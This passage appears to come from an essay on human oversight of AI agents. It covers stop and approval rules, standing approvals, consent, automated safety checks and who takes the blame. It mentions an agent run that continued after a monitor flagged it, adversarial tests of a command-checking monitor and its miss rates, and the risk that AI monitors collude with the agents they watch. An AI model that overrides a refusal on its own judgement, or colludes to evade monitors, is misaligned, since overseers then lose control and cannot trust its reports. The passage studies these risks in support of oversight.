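Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example that seems to count against the asymmetry. A self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and they say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The child might press it for no good reason and be stranded by the road.

The asymmetry doesn't require the car to obey the toddler, because a parent approved the journey and the toddler never had the standing to cancel it. But the people responsible for the car should settle who has that standing before the journey starts. If the car could decide mid-journey that a passenger was too childish to be obeyed, an adult would have no reliable way to stop it.

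Deployers also need to decide what stopping means, and should design a safe way to stop before the agent begins. A passenger who says "stop" on a motorway wants the car to pull over safely, not brake in the fast lane. Similarly, an agent that halts halfway through moving a database might lose more data than one that finishes the move or undoes it.

A harder case involves an overseer with full authority. At three in the morning, a hospital's AI agent detects that someone is copying patient records and asks the engineer on call for permission to disconnect the server. She is half asleep, thinks it is another false alarm, and refuses. Under the rule, the agent has to leave the server connected while it calls a second engineer and the head of security, even if neither answers and the theft continues.

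The hospital could prevent this with a standing approval, given in advance by people who are awake. The approval might let the agent disconnect that server for up to an hour if copying passes a certain limit, and require two engineers to cancel the disconnection. The agent would be acting on a valid approval, and the engineer would know she couldn't cancel the disconnection alone.

Nobody can foresee every emergency, so the rule will sometimes lead to a worse result than an agent's own judgement would, but it is still the better rule. An agent that could override refusals whenever it judged the stakes high enough would be deciding when human oversight applies, and its judgement of the stakes is one of the things an overseer is there to check. An attacker could also exploit such an exception by making an ordinary request look like an emergency.

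The same asymmetry can help a deployer stop its own agents faster. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Software could have paused the agent at the first flag without waiting for anyone's approval. Automatic pauses would also interrupt some harmless work, since monitors raise false alarms.

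### Does consent law protect the right people?

Consent law mainly protects the person who consents, while oversight often protects other people. A patient's consent protects her own body, but when a charity's database officer approves the deletion of 4,000 tenant records, the tenants bear most of the risk. One could object that only the tenants' interests matter, not whether the officer approved freely and with understanding.

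The overseer's freedom and understanding help protect the tenants. If the agent misleads her or her director threatens her, she can't do the job the tenants need her to do. These conditions therefore apply to her for a different reason than they apply to a patient.

The objection does show that her approval doesn't count as the tenants' own consent. If the charity has promised to ask the tenants before sharing their records, it has to ask them, however careful she is.

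The tenants also need a way to complain, because she may have no reason to. The checklist in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* covers whether a user can contest an action after it happens and whether the records are good enough to settle the dispute. A deployer should offer the same to outsiders the action affects.

### Is the test too costly?

If each of the six conditions held in 95 per cent of cases, and the conditions failed independently, all six would hold in only about 74 per cent. A deployer that demanded strong evidence that every condition held for every request would have to disregard or repeat about a quarter of its approvals.

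This is a good argument against applying the full test to everything. A standing approval is enough for most requests to rename a folder or pay £50, so they shouldn't reach a person. Some of the most useful improvements also take little effort after the first time, such as giving a new payee its own button or showing where an account number came from.

The test requests are harder for small organisations to use. A firm with six reviewers could estimate their average performance by giving each one ten tests and combining the results, but a good average could hide one reviewer who approves everything. If the firm can't test each reviewer enough to find out, it has two options that would be more honest than citing a click as human oversight. It could have the agent prepare serious actions and leave a person to carry them out or, where the law allows, let the agent act without approval and disclose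 this.

### Why keep a person if software catches more?

Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. A deployer that uses such a check probably doesn't also need a person to approve routine commands.

As a backup to the software check, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it had allowed, or about 5 per cent, compared with their overall rate of 13.6 per cent. The commands that got past the software seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A deployer therefore can't estimate how safe two checks are together by assuming that each fails independently.

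There are still reasons to keep a person involved in serious actions. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and co-authors work, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic examples designed to find its weaknesses.

Its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them.

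A more basic reason is that software can estimate a risk but can't accept it on the company's behalf. Even if a very accurate check predicts that the supplier's new account is genuine, someone with authority still has to decide whether to skip the usual phone call.

A person could be most useful reviewing actions that the check has already found suspicious. Anthropic's own system goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session. The user then sees only a few requests, all of them already suspicious, so a careful look is more likely to be worthwhile. But she has also been waiting for the agent to finish, and may be inclined to approve the next action without much scrutiny. The request should therefore explain why the check blocked the action.

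### Who takes the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

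A test of validity could make this worse. If a valid approval moves some responsibility to the overseer, a deployer has a reason to certify that every approval was valid. The finance manager would then face a file of certificates that she was competent, informed and free to refuse.

Independent examination would help, and so would a rule that a deployer who failed to provide the conditions for a valid approval can't use that approval against the overseer. Missing test requests should normally lead to a shorter queue or more training, because a reviewer who expects punishment may start refusing everything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that developers tell users to double-check the output without giving them the means to do it well. The researchers want deployers to rotate overseers and train them to recognise their own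 fatigue.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that people should be answerable in proportion to their influence and control. It notes that different people may commission a system, maintain its evidence, approve its use and act on its output. In the £48,000 case, the people who designed the approval screen should answer for putting two decisions on one button and leaving out the email. Whoever set up the agent should answer for letting it take bank details from an unknown sender. The manager noticed that the account number was new and asked about it, but the company had given her nobody to ask except the agent.
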